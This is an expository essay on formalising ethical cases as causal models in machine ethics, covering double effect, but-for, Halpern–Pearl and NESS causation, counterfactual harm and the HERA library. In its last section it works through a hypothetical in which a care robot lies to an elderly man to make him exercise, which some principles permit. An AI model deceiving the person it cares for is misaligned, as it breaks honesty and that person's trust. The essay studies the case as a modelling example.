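# Encoding Ethical Cases as Causal Models: Completeness and Hidden Bias in Machine Ethics

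## What it means to formalise an ethical case

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that tries to build ethical considerations into machines' decisions. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes its aim as moral behaviour in machines that follows from given ethical theories and rules. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes an early program that advised a nurse whose patient refused an antibiotic either to accept the refusal or to go back and try to change the patient's mind. Such a program has only a description of the patient to work from, which someone has to write in a formal language. The writer decides which facts count, what causes what, what the options are and which outcomes are good or bad. The resulting description is the *encoding* of the case, and all of the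 program's advice depends on it.

Many machines have moral consequences without needing an encoding. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor (2009) distinguishes four kinds of agent, a scheme the field still uses. An *ethical impact agent* has good or bad effects, as when a digital watch helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine is programmed to pay out the right sum, but nothing inside it represents honesty. An *explicit ethical agent* takes in ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full moral agents, such as adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allows that the difference between implicit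 and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

Only explicit agents need a written case. The designer of a cash machine settles its ethics in advance. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out that this gets harder when systems operate in changing and uncertain surroundings, where nobody can work out at design time the ethics of every action a system might take. The system then has to evaluate its options as they come up. It still cannot set its own standards of right and wrong, so Dennis and Fisher hold whoever develops or deploys it responsible for its reasoning.

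Moor compares such a machine to a chess program, which can play well without consciousness if it has adequate information about the game and a good way of processing it. The comparison makes the job look easier than it is, because there is no agreed list of what a complete description of a hospital ward must include. Every chess player agrees that a complete description of a position consists of the pieces on their squares, whose move it is, and a few facts about earlier moves.

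Some researchers would deny that reasoning from an encoding is enough to make a machine an explicit ethical agent. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, argue that a machine which receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and picks the action with the best result remains an implicit agent, however well it calculates. They hold that explicit agency also requires enough autonomy that nobody can guarantee beforehand that the machine will choose an ethical action. Many systems that reason from a hand-written case would count as implicit agents by that standard. Whichever label is right, whoever wrote the table has already made most of the ethical judgements by choosing its numbers.

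### What the designer writes down

The usual practice case is the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the version called Bystander at the Switch in *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985), a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can throw a switch and turn the trolley onto a spur, where it will kill one workman instead. Thomson judged that the bystander may do so, and most people agree, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists dissenters, including Thomson herself in later work.

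To formalise even this small case, a designer must specify three things. The first is the situation: five people in one place, one in another, a switch, and a bystander who can throw it or leave it. The second is the causal dynamics, meaning what would follow from each option. The third is the moral principle that the program applies, together with the values that the principle needs, such as how bad a death is.

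Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, argue that the field has concentrated on ethical principles and neglected the dynamics. Some earlier encodings of the trolley problem made the death of one man an intrinsic effect of pulling the lever. Under a principle that forbids intrinsically bad acts, pulling the lever then has much the same status as shooting someone, which Sarmiento and colleagues call "a product of the formalisation". They instead let the action affect only the movement of the trolley and derive the deaths from that. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, had already criticised programs that get "atomic answers" in place of the underlying dynamics.

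The habit persists, sometimes by choice. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) present a reasoner in which each candidate action comes with true-or-false flags such as deliberate lie, serious harm and danger to human life. In their first example, an attacker asks where someone is. The truthful answer arrives already flagged as dangerous to that person, so the reasoner does not work out the danger itself. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their formal guarantees hold relative to the description. If the description misclassifies manipulation as honest persuasion, a formally correct decision can still be wrong.

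### The switch case as a causal model

A causal model is an explicit description of the dynamics. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, set out the standard form. The modeller describes the world with variables, each with a range of possible values, and connects them with *structural equations*, each of which fixes the value of one variable from the values of others. Factors outside the model determine the *exogenous* variables, and the equations determine the *endogenous* ones.

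Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a joint paper with Max Kleiman-Weiner, encodes the switch case with three endogenous variables. A is the action, 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 if not. O₁ is 1 if the five die and 0 if they live. O₂ is 1 if the man on the side track dies and 0 if he lives. An exogenous variable, here called U, stands for whatever leads the bystander to act or to hold back. The equations are:

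- A = U
- O₁ = 1 − A
- O₂ = A

If U is 0, then A is 0, so O₁ is 1 and O₂ is 0. This means the bystander does nothing and the five die. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the modeller performs an *intervention*, which means setting a variable by hand, removing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. Setting A to 1 (written A ← 1) removes the equation A = U. The other two equations then give O₁ = 0 and O₂ = 1. The table shows this intervention and two more, all starting from U = 0.

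| Intervention | A | O₁ | O₂ | Who dies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 | the five |
| A ← 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | the one |
| O₁ ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nobody |
| A ← 1 and O₂ ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | nobody |

The third row shows why these equations cannot be solved as ordinary algebra. Setting O₁ = 0 in O₁ = 1 − A and solving for A would give A = 1, meaning that the bystander pulled the lever. Halpern and Hitchcock compare the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, which works only from right to left. If the five leap clear, the lever stays where it was and the man on the side track is unharmed. This is the best outcome, but no value of A produces it, so it is not one of the bystander's options.

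The *but-for test* needs only the first two rows. An act is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred without the act. Courts use the test to decide who caused an injury. Here the bystander held back and the five died, and under A ← 1 they would have lived, so holding back was a but-for cause of their deaths. Pulling the lever would have been a but-for cause of the one man's death in the same sense. Thomson would object to this symmetry, since in her view a bystander who leaves the switch alone kills nobody and merely lets five people die. The three equations don't record that difference, so they are too little for applying a principle that treats killing as worse than letting die, though they are enough for one that only counts deaths.

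The but-for test also has a well-known gap in cases of *overdetermination*, where a second factor would have been enough to produce the outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a forest fire that either lightning (L) or an arsonist's match (ML) could have started alone, so the fire is F = max(L, ML). When both occur, removing either one leaves the fire burning, so neither counts as a cause under the test. More elaborate definitions of causation exist largely to deal with such cases.

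Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once a modeller has picked the variables in a causal model, the world determines which equations among them are correct, and in principle anyone can check. But they call the choice of variables subjective, and two competent people can choose differently, which matters especially for ethics.

### The doctrine of double effect

The principle that designers most often pair with trolley cases, and the one that asks most of the causal layer, is the *doctrine of double effect*. It has its roots in Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to the doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. A traditional formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets four conditions:

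1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

An intervention can test the third condition, as the last row of the table shows for the switch case. If we pull the lever but also set O₂ to 0, so that the man on the side track survives, the five still live. His death therefore doesn't help save them and counts as a side effect. Thomson describes a similar check, noting that the bystander could still have saved the five if the one workman had gone out of existence just before the bystander acted, though she thought this too simple as a full account of using someone. In the companion case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person in front of it, so the five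 are not saved if the collision is removed. Many people who accept pulling the lever reject pushing the person, and the doctrine may explain this contrast.

The other conditions need more than equations. No variable above represents what the bystander intends, so formal treatments use a causal agency model, which adds actions, intentions and utilities to a causal model. The fourth condition, a proportionately grave reason, needs numbers. In the version Dennis and Fisher use, the utilities of all the consequences must add up to more than zero. This translation is defensible but looser than some philosophers would want. Plausible accounts of the doctrine also require the agent to look for a less harmful alternative, and the total can be positive even when such an alternative existed.

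### Unintended bias

Dennis and Fisher report on their group's work applying this doctrine to a smart home. In their example, there was a fire and it was dark, and the house could turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. The encoding had four causal rules: the lights are on if the house turns them on; people can see if the lights are on or it is daytime; they leave if there is an evacuation attempt and they can see; and they are safe if they leave or there is no danger. The designers assigned a utility of +10 to people's safety and −1 to the lights being on, to account for the electricity.

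They expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate, but the program classed that plan as impermissible. By the but-for test, the lights being on was a cause of people getting out, and this had negative utility, so a bad effect was the means to a good one. The total of +9 made no difference, because under the doctrine a bad means is forbidden whatever the balance of good and bad. (In the simplified version that Dennis and Fisher print, the lights being on is also an intended effect, so the second condition fails as well.) The program had applied the doctrine as written. The problem came from attaching the cost of electricity to the state of the lights. It could have been attached to a separate consequence further downstream, which is roughly the repair that Dennis and Fisher now lean towards.

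This is *unintended bias*, which here means a systematic skew in the verdicts that comes from the encoding and that its author did not choose and would not endorse. It is systematic because the same model would block the rescue in any fire after dark, and a designer who assigned values to other useful things in the same way would get similar refusals elsewhere.

Other value judgements are chosen openly. Drechsler and Plump give the protection of life priority 100, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40, so their reasoner ranks lying to the attacker above revealing where the person is. The priorities are listed in a table that anyone can inspect and change, so a reader who thinks privacy deserves more than 40 can raise it. Drechsler and Plump say plainly that their ranking is not a universal truth. *Embedded Ethics: Some Technical and Ethical Challenges* claims more broadly that formal methods let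 people identify subjective choices and locate them more precisely. The smart home case suggests a limit to this, because the −1 was also visible and its effect still surprised the people who had entered it.

Unintended bias also differs from the statistical kind that dominates public discussion of AI, in which a system learns from records that under-represent or misdescribe some group and reproduces the distortion. Zhong and colleagues treat algorithmic fairness and bias as a separate subject and leave them out of their survey. The smart-home model learned nothing from data. Its designers wrote its four rules and two utilities by hand, so a larger or fairer dataset would have changed nothing. Both kinds of bias can occur in hybrid systems, which learn some of their utilities from data and apply an explicit principle to them.

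The definition is weak where it says "would not endorse", because applying it requires asking someone. Dennis and Fisher admit that the researchers behind the smart home could not at first agree on a satisfactory resolution. When the people encoding a case disagree about a verdict, it may be unclear whether they have found a bias or an uncomfortable consequence of a principle they accept.

Anyone who writes such a description faces two questions. The first is whether it can be complete, meaning that nothing left out would change the verdict. Thomson saw that the bystander in her own example would not know if the five were Mafia members in workmen's clothes who had tied the one man to the spur. Nallur sets a stricter standard and calls an agent ethically complete only if it can deal ethically with all situations, including those its designer never anticipated, though weaker definitions are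 possible. The second question is whether the description can be free of unintended bias, so that any bias in the verdicts is one its author chose or would accept. The questions are distinct, since a model can omit many facts that make no moral difference without being worse for it. But they are related, because the smart-home model included every fact about the fire that a rescuer would have asked for, yet the proposed fix for its bias was to add a variable.

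## Why a list of actions and outcomes is not enough

Instead of writing causal equations, a designer could give the program a list of actions, each with the deaths and rescues that go with it. Sarmiento and colleagues argue that most systems in machine ethics work roughly like this, because they have no mechanism for establishing causal relations. They exempt a handful, including earlier systems from their own group. Without such a mechanism, a designer has only two ways to connect an action to a consequence, and both can distort the case.

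Including the death in the definition of the action, a shortcut from the previous section, makes pulling the lever resemble shooting someone. It also makes five deaths part of the definition of "do nothing". Both options then count as bad in themselves, so a program that applies the first condition of double effect rejects both before comparing their outcomes.

The other shortcut is to compare the world at the start and end of a case and attribute every difference to the agent. This works in the plain trolley case. But if a hitman shoots one of the people before the bystander diverts the trolley, the program attributes that death to the bystander, because the victim was alive at the start and dead at the end. Sarmiento and colleagues hold that such errors become unavoidable once other agents can act and several things can happen at the same time, as is normal outside thought experiments.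 They think the shortcuts survived because researchers worked on cases with few factors, certain outcomes and two or three options. Real decisions, such as whether to make a vaccine compulsory, have none of these features.

Their remedy for both shortcuts is to have the action move only the trolley. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, had already built a trolley model of this kind. They used the *event calculus*, a logical formalism in which events switch time-varying properties of the world, called *fluents*, on and off. The tracks are divided into numbered sections, and throwing the switch only moves the train from section 0 of the main track to section 0 of the side track. The rest happens through automatic events, which occur without any agent as soon as their preconditions hold. "Run" moves the train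 one section along. "Crash" occurs when the train and a group of people are on the same section, and it stops the train and kills those people. If the agent throws the switch at time 0, the program calculates that the train hits the one person on section 3 of the side track at time 4.

The same rules cover the companion case, in which the agent pushes an onlooker off a bridge. Pushing changes only where the onlooker is, and the crash rule determines what follows. An earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya needed separate rules for each variant, and those rules included a label for whether the killing was intentional. Berreby and colleagues object that whoever wrote the label had already answered the moral question. A model with dynamics also handles the hitman case easily. His shot kills the victim before the crash, so the crash has no effect on that person and the model traces the death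 to the shot.

### The causal information behind each principle

How much causal information a program needs depends on the moral principle it applies. *Act utilitarianism* forbids an action if another available action has better consequences overall. To apply it, a program needs to forecast the consequences of each option, which it can do by intervening on a causal model. If the forecasts are right, the program does not need to work out which factor was responsible for which effect.

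Applying *double effect* requires knowing how an action produces its outcomes as well as what they are, since the third condition depends on whether the bad effect helps to bring about the good one. Berreby and colleagues' first rule for this forbids an action that leads to an undesirable event which in turn leads to a desirable one. That rule alone fails on the trolley problem because the good outcome, the train not hitting the five, is not an event. They therefore added a second relation, *prevents*, and wrote four rules, one for each combination of causing and preventing. In the bridge case, the crash with the onlooker prevents the crash with the five, so the program forbids the push. In the switch case, the switch itself prevents the crash with the five, and the death on the side track does not prevent anything.

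Prevention is harder to compute than causation because the program has to represent an event that never occurred and check that it would otherwise have happened. Stopping a car on an empty road, for example, doesn't prevent a collision. For one event to prevent another, Berreby and colleagues require that the first removes some precondition of the second, directly or further up the causal chain, and that all the second event's other preconditions hold.

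They also merge the condition about intention into the one about means, because they assume that intending an event is equivalent to using it as a means. This is convenient but too permissive. A bystander who pulls the lever because he has always wanted the man on the side track dead would pass their test, since the death is not a means to saving anyone.

*Kant's ban on using people merely as means* also depends on how an action leads to its outcome. The program must establish whether a person's involvement causally contributes to the agent's goal. The ban can apply even when that person is not harmed, so the program must trace causal paths through people as well as through bad effects. It also needs information about whose ends the action serves, which causal equations do not contain.

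*Blame* concerns past events, so the program has to find the actual cause, meaning what brought about this particular outcome. Sarmiento and colleagues base their model on the legal scholar Richard Wright's account of tort law, the law of civil injuries. In this account, a court first identifies conduct that could make someone liable, such as negligence, then establishes whether that conduct contributed to the injury, and finally considers whether other causes reduce or cancel the liability. Wright insists that the second step is purely factual and that policy belongs in the other two. A program that combines the steps will mix judgements about who deserves blame into what looks like a description of events.

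### Whether a consequentialist needs only outcomes

Consequentialists judge actions only by their results, and one form of consequentialism, act utilitarianism, needs little of this machinery. The machinery separates results the agent caused from results others caused, but a utilitarian cares only about the total. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, Limarga, Song and colleagues formalised five consequentialist principles and proved that all five satisfy Consequential Equivalence, under which two plans that end in the same state have the same moral status, whatever happened on the way. In the hitman case, the victim dies whichever option the bystander takes, so the death cancels out when a utilitarian program compares the options. Forecasting the end states still requires causal knowledge, but once the forecasts exist, a table of actions and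 their end states is enough.

Problems arise with principles that compare the final state with the initial one. One of the five, which Limarga and colleagues call Hedonism, permits a plan only if things are better afterwards than before. In their example of a robot in a burning building, with safety as the only value, it permits no plan, because the employees are still unhurt when the robot starts. Another, No New Harm, forbids plans that introduce a harm, unless that harm would be present at the end of every available plan. This exception clears the bystander in the hitman case without any causal reasoning.

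No New Harm also excuses people it should not. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, describes Albert, who can camp at a safe site or at an easier, unsafe one where his campfire will burn down the forest. A pyromaniac will burn the forest down anyway, so every plan open to Albert ends with a burnt forest, and No New Harm excuses him. A learning system that maximises reward also gets this case wrong. With 10 points for safe camping, 20 for unsafe camping and −100 for the fire, safe camping totals −90 and unsafe camping −80, so the system learns to camp unsafely.

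A committed consequentialist can accept this, because the forest is lost either way and Albert had an easier walk. That is a coherent position about what to do, but it gives no basis for judging whether Albert deserves blame. Herlau's own system penalises the agent only for fires it actually caused, and in this toy setting the agent learns to camp safely.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, extend the argument with a medical example. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Half of the 40% unaffected by treatment 1 recover on their own, so both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%. A program that compares only outcomes cannot distinguish them. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

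To capture this preference, Richens and colleagues compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, here no treatment. *Harm* is the expected loss of utility in the cases where the person would have been better off under the default, and *benefit* is the expected gain in the cases where the person would have been worse off. They prove that the two always account for the whole difference in expected utility (E[U]) between an action and the default:

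E[U | action] − E[U | default] = expected benefit − expected harm

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 in both cases, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them.

The figure of 0.1 is based on the assumption that the patients whom treatment 2 kills had the same even chance of recovery as everyone else. If it killed only patients who were going to die anyway, the harm would be 0, and if it killed only those who would have recovered, the harm would be 0.2. A trial would show the same survival rates in all three situations, so whoever writes the causal model determines the harm figure by choosing among these assumptions.

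The main theorem concerns *factual objectives*, scores that depend only on the context, the action and the outcome. Expected utility and rewards learned from human feedback are examples. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that, for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes depend on actions will make a policy that maximises the objective take strictly harmful actions, even if the system retrains in the new environment. A policy that maximises an objective with a penalty subtracted for counterfactual harm never takes strictly harmful actions, but computing that objective requires the causal model.

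The theorem assumes that the action and the outcome have no hidden common causes, and that the agent has a default action and at least two others. It also assumes that the person's utility depends on outcomes to the extent that the best result of each of these actions is better than the worst result of any other. These conditions are mild, but the theorem proves only that a damaging change exists and does not show that one is likely. The result need not trouble a utilitarian who sees nothing wrong with treatment 2, but it matters to designers who hope to avoid harm by adjusting the scores for outcomes.

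In its simple form, Richens and colleagues' definition of harm applies a but-for test to welfare, so it can fail when a second factor would have done the same damage. They acknowledge that some cases need a measure that follows particular causal paths, and they note that the puzzle cases in the philosophy of harm are identical to those in the study of actual causation.

### Two factories and one lake

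Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pollution case. A village gets its drinking water from a plant on a river that flows out of a lake. The plant can treat the water only while a pollution indicator stays below a threshold. Two factories discharge wastewater into the lake, one making internet-connected speakers and the other making life-saving medicines. The medicine factory normally cleans its wastewater first, but its treatment plant has been out of order since the beginning of the month. Either factory's discharge alone is enough to bring the lake to the threshold. An automated agent runs production at each factory.

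The village loses its water in both versions. In one, the speaker factory starts production a few hours before the medicine factory, so the speaker wastewater does the damage before the medicine wastewater can. This is *preemptive* overdetermination. In the other, both factories start at the same moment, which makes the overdetermination *duplicative*.

Under the but-for test, starting speaker production was not a cause, because without the speaker factory the medicine wastewater would still have reached the lake and the village would still have lost its water. The same reasoning applies to the medicine factory, so by this test neither factory's decision caused the loss. Worse, each automated agent could run the test before acting, find that its own launch makes no difference and go ahead. Sarmiento and colleagues expect a sound test to identify both launches as causes when they are simultaneous,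 and only the speaker launch when it comes first. They add that such cases are common in pollution, suicide and economic loss, and that several of the systems that reason about causes still rely on the but-for test.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The best-known replacement keeps the but-for idea but allows the modeller to apply it under altered circumstances. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, set out a version that researchers usually date to its journal publication in 2005. In a given causal model and with the exogenous variables fixed, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

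- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
- **AC2.** The modeller can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and can find alternative values x′ for X and w′ for W such that: (a) setting X to x′ and W to w′ makes the outcome disappear; and (b) with X kept at x, the outcome still occurs when any part of W takes its values from w′ and any part of Z returns to its actual values.
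- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

X can stand for several variables, and AC3 excludes unnecessary ones. Without AC3, lighting a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. Halpern and Pearl call this definition preliminary but very close to their final one.

For the simultaneous launches, let S be 1 if the speaker factory starts, M be 1 if the medicine factory starts, and D be 1 if the village is deprived of water. The broken treatment plant stays in the background, so D = max(S, M). To test S = 1, put M in W and set it to 0:

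1. Both factories started and the village lost its water, so AC1 holds.
2. With M = 0, changing S to 0 gives D = 0, so AC2(a) holds.
3. With M = 0 and S kept at 1, D is still 1, so AC2(b) holds.
4. S is a single variable, so AC3 holds.

Starting speaker production was a cause, and by symmetry so was starting medicine production.

The same three variables give the wrong answer when the speaker factory starts first, because nothing in them records the order and both launches still count as causes. Halpern and Pearl conclude that a model of preemption must contain a variable whose value depends on which candidate did the work. Their own illustration has two children throwing rocks at a bottle. For the lake, the modeller can add SP (the speaker wastewater takes the lake to the threshold) and MP (the medicine wastewater does so):

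- SP = S
- MP = 1 if M = 1 and SP = 0, otherwise 0
- D = max(SP, MP)

The speaker launch passes as before. To test the medicine launch, we set S to 0. Changing M to 0 then gives D = 0, so AC2(a) holds. But AC2(b) requires the outcome to still occur when MP returns to its actual value of 0. With S = 0, M = 1 and MP = 0, the village keeps its water, so AC2(b) fails. No other division of the variables satisfies both conditions, so the medicine launch was not a cause.

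That result depends on a scenario in which the medicine factory discharges untreated wastewater into a clean lake and the lake stays below the threshold, which is impossible under the model's own equations. Sarmiento and colleagues object to this feature of the definition and quote Halpern, who conceded in 2018 that such reasoning is "sort of violating the way the world works". They also point out that definitions in this family differ over which altered circumstances they allow, and they regard that choice as closer to policy than to fact. The objection has some force, but a test can use an impossible scenario and still sort causes correctly.

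### Wright's NESS test

Wright's alternative is NESS, which stands for *necessary element of a sufficient set*. A condition was a cause of an outcome if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually held beforehand and were together sufficient for the outcome, and if the set would not have been sufficient without it. The outcome may have had other sufficient sets as well.

When the factories start together, there are two such sets. One contains only the speaker launch. The other contains the medicine launch and the broken treatment plant, and needs both to be sufficient. Both launches and the breakdown are therefore causes, although the Halpern–Pearl model above left the breakdown in the background.

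When the speaker factory starts first, whether the medicine launch is a cause depends on what "sufficient" means. The medicine launch and the broken treatment plant still logically guarantee that the village loses its water. But Wright requires *causal* sufficiency, meaning that every condition in the relevant causal law was actually met. The medicine launch is not a cause because the lake was already at the threshold when the medicine wastewater reached it.

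| Test | Causes if both start together | Causes if speakers start first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| But-for | neither launch | neither launch |
| Halpern–Pearl, with S, M and D only | both launches | both launches |
| Halpern–Pearl, with SP and MP added | both launches | speaker launch |
| NESS, with causal sufficiency | both launches | speaker launch |

(For simultaneous launches, the third row needs a different equation, MP = M, since neither discharge blocks the other.)

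The two replacements are closer than the dispute between their supporters suggests. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing bad outcomes in systems of several autonomous agents, proves that in *monotone* models, roughly those in which adding a factor can never undo the outcome, a variable is a NESS cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal cause under a later, modified Halpern–Pearl test. Under that test, a cause may consist of several variables together. When the launches are simultaneous, for example, the two launches together are the cause under the modified test, and each is a cause under the NESS test. The proof does not extend to the preemptive case, because the model with SP and MP is not monotone when one discharge blocks the other.

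### Programs that trace causes

Berreby, Sarmiento and their colleagues implement these ideas in *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming in which a solver computes the sets of facts that satisfy a collection of rules. For ethical modelling, they prefer event-based formalisms to structural equations. A structural equation represents "the lamp is on" and "someone switches the lamp on" as the same kind of variable, but an account of responsibility has to distinguish conditions from changes, and acts from omissions.

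*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) distinguishes four causal relations. An event *causes* or *prevents* an automatic event, but it can only *enable* or *exclude* another agent's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, then Pat causes the harm and John enables Pat's action. The program treats an omission as an event that occurs when an agent could have acted and did not, so it can also trace the omission's consequences.

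Once the program has found a causal link, it runs counterfactual checks on it. One is the but-for test, which now helps to measure responsibility instead of deciding what counts as a cause. In another, the program checks whether the outcome would have happened without the act, whatever anyone else chose to do. If the speaker factory had not started first, the village would still have lost its water, given what the medicine factory went on to do. But the medicine factory's agent could have held back, so the loss was not inevitable, and the speaker factory has a weaker excuse than it would under the but-for test alone.

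Sarmiento and colleagues build the NESS test into an *action language*, a formal language for describing how actions change the world. Each event has preconditions, triggering conditions and effects. Time advances in steps, and several events can happen in one step. An event is a direct cause of a fluent being true if the fluent was false before the event, the event made it true, and it has stayed true since. The program then finds what triggered that event and works backwards until it reaches an agent's action or the initial state.

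In the preemptive case, the speaker factory starts at step 0 and its wastewater reaches the lake at step 1, when the medicine factory also starts. By step 2 the lake is over the threshold and the village's plant fails. More wastewater enters the lake at step 2, but the fluent "over the threshold" is already true, so this discharge changes nothing and the chain from the medicine factory ends there. At step 3 the village has no water. The program can reach this verdict using only a record of which event changed what, without considering an impossible scenario.

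Sarmiento and colleagues prove three theorems about the program, one each for direct NESS causes, NESS causes through a chain, and the actual causes of an event. Each theorem shows that the program is *sound*, meaning that everything it reports as a cause is a cause under their definition, and *complete*, meaning that it reports every such cause. The theorems assume that the condition under investigation is an "or" of "and"s with no redundant alternatives, and is neither trivially true nor contradictory. They also assume a deterministic setting with time in discrete steps. Other researchers have studied settings beyond these limits in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) and *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026).

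Completeness in this sense does not show that the case has been fully encoded. The theorems relate a program to a definition, and either the definition or the description of the case can still be wrong. The definition is open to dispute. In one example from Sarmiento and colleagues, three switches are wired in parallel in a circuit that will electrocute a man strapped to electrodes. One agent closes the second switch. Later, two others close the third switch and turn on the power at the same moment. Sarmiento and colleagues count all three acts as causes. They admit they were tempted to exclude the third switch because the second was already closed, but they decided that precedence here affects responsibility, not causation. They also leave prevention to future work, so their causal program cannot yet derive that pulling the lever saved the five, which is required for applying double effect.

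The description of the case can also go wrong in less visible ways, such as in the length of its time steps. The two factories started a few hours apart. If each step stands for an hour, the program finds that the medicine factory did not cause the loss of water. If each step stands for a day, both launches fall into the same step, the case becomes duplicative, and the program finds that the medicine factory was a cause. Both answers are sound and complete relative to their encodings. A designer who chose daily steps to save computing time would, without deciding anything about blame, have built a program that regularly blames latecomers for damage already done.

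## Encoding actions, consequences and intentions in one causal model

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel fully define the *causal agency model* in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. It extends a causal model with the intentions and utilities that double effect requires. HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that takes a model of a case and a moral principle, checks the principle's conditions against the model, and returns a verdict and any conditions that failed. The library contains several principles because Lindner and colleagues don't want designers to have to pick the right one. They expect more people to accept an action that several principles permit, and a robot can hesitate and ask a human when its principles give different verdicts.

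A causal agency model has six parts:

- *Actions* (A): true-or-false variables for what the agent can do, including one for refraining.
- *Consequences* (C): true-or-false variables for what may follow.
- *Equations* (F): a structural equation for each consequence, with no loops, so that no variable depends on itself.
- *Intentions* (I): for each action, a set listing what the agent intends by it.
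- *Utilities* (u): a whole number for each action and consequence.
- *Options* (W): the choices open to the agent, each of which makes exactly one action true.

The set of intentions for an action must contain the action itself. It cannot contain both a statement and its negation, and the action must causally influence any consequence in the set. The formal definition assigns utilities only to the variables, but the worked examples also assign them to bad outcomes that do not happen, and the verdicts depend on those utilities.

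HERA uses the but-for test for causation and applies it to consequences as well as actions. Lindner and colleagues know Halpern's more elaborate definitions but consider them irrelevant to their purposes. They call anything that an action causes in the but-for sense a "direct consequence", however long the causal chain.

Under double effect, HERA permits an action if five conditions hold:

1. The action's own utility is at least 0.
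2. No intended consequence has negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has positive utility.
4. No consequence with negative utility is a but-for cause of a consequence with positive utility.
5. The utilities of the action's direct consequences add up to more than 0.

HERA splits the traditional condition about intention into two and replaces "a proportionately grave reason" with a sum.

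### Three cases under three principles

Lindner and colleagues apply their principles to three dilemmas. The equations below are theirs, with words replacing their letters and := as the one-way equals sign.

In the trolley case, the bystander intends to throw the switch and prevent the five deaths:

- one dies := switch
- five die := not switch

The utilities count lives: −1 if the one dies and +1 if not, −5 if the five die and +5 if not.

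In the boat case, an overloaded ship is about to sink with four people aboard. If the crew throw the biggest of them into the sea, the ship will stay afloat and the other three will live.

- ship sinks := not throw
- big passenger dies := throw or ship sinks
- three die := ship sinks

The utilities are −1 and +1 for the big passenger and −3 and +3 for the other three. The sinking has no value of its own. The crew intend to throw the big passenger overboard and save the other three.

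In the lying case, a care robot wants the elderly and unmotivated Mr Smith to exercise. It falsely tells him that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him.

- false belief := lie
- motivated := false belief
- exercises := motivated
- healthy := exercises

The false belief has a utility of −1, health +5 and ill health −5. The robot intends to lie and to make Mr Smith healthy.

The utilitarian principle permits acting and forbids refraining in all three cases. The total utility is 4 for acting and −4 for refraining in the trolley case, 2 and −4 on the boat, and 4 and −5 in Mr Smith's home.

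The *Pareto principle* permits any option that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it keeps all the other's good consequences, adds no bad ones and is better in at least one respect. In the trolley case, neither option dominates, because someone dies under each who would live under the other. Neither option dominates in the lying case either, since lying is worse for Mr Smith's beliefs and not lying is worse for his health. In the boat case, throwing the big passenger overboard dominates refraining, because he dies either way and throwing him saves three others.

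Double effect permits throwing the switch, since the one man's death is only a side effect and the total is 4. It forbids the lie, because the false belief is bad and is a but-for cause of Mr Smith's health. A designer who thinks lying is wrong in itself can attach the −1 to the lie instead of the false belief. The principle still forbids the lie, but now because the action itself is bad, so the robot would give a different explanation.

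| Principle | Throw switch | Refrain | Throw man overboard | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Double effect | permitted | not applicable | permitted | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

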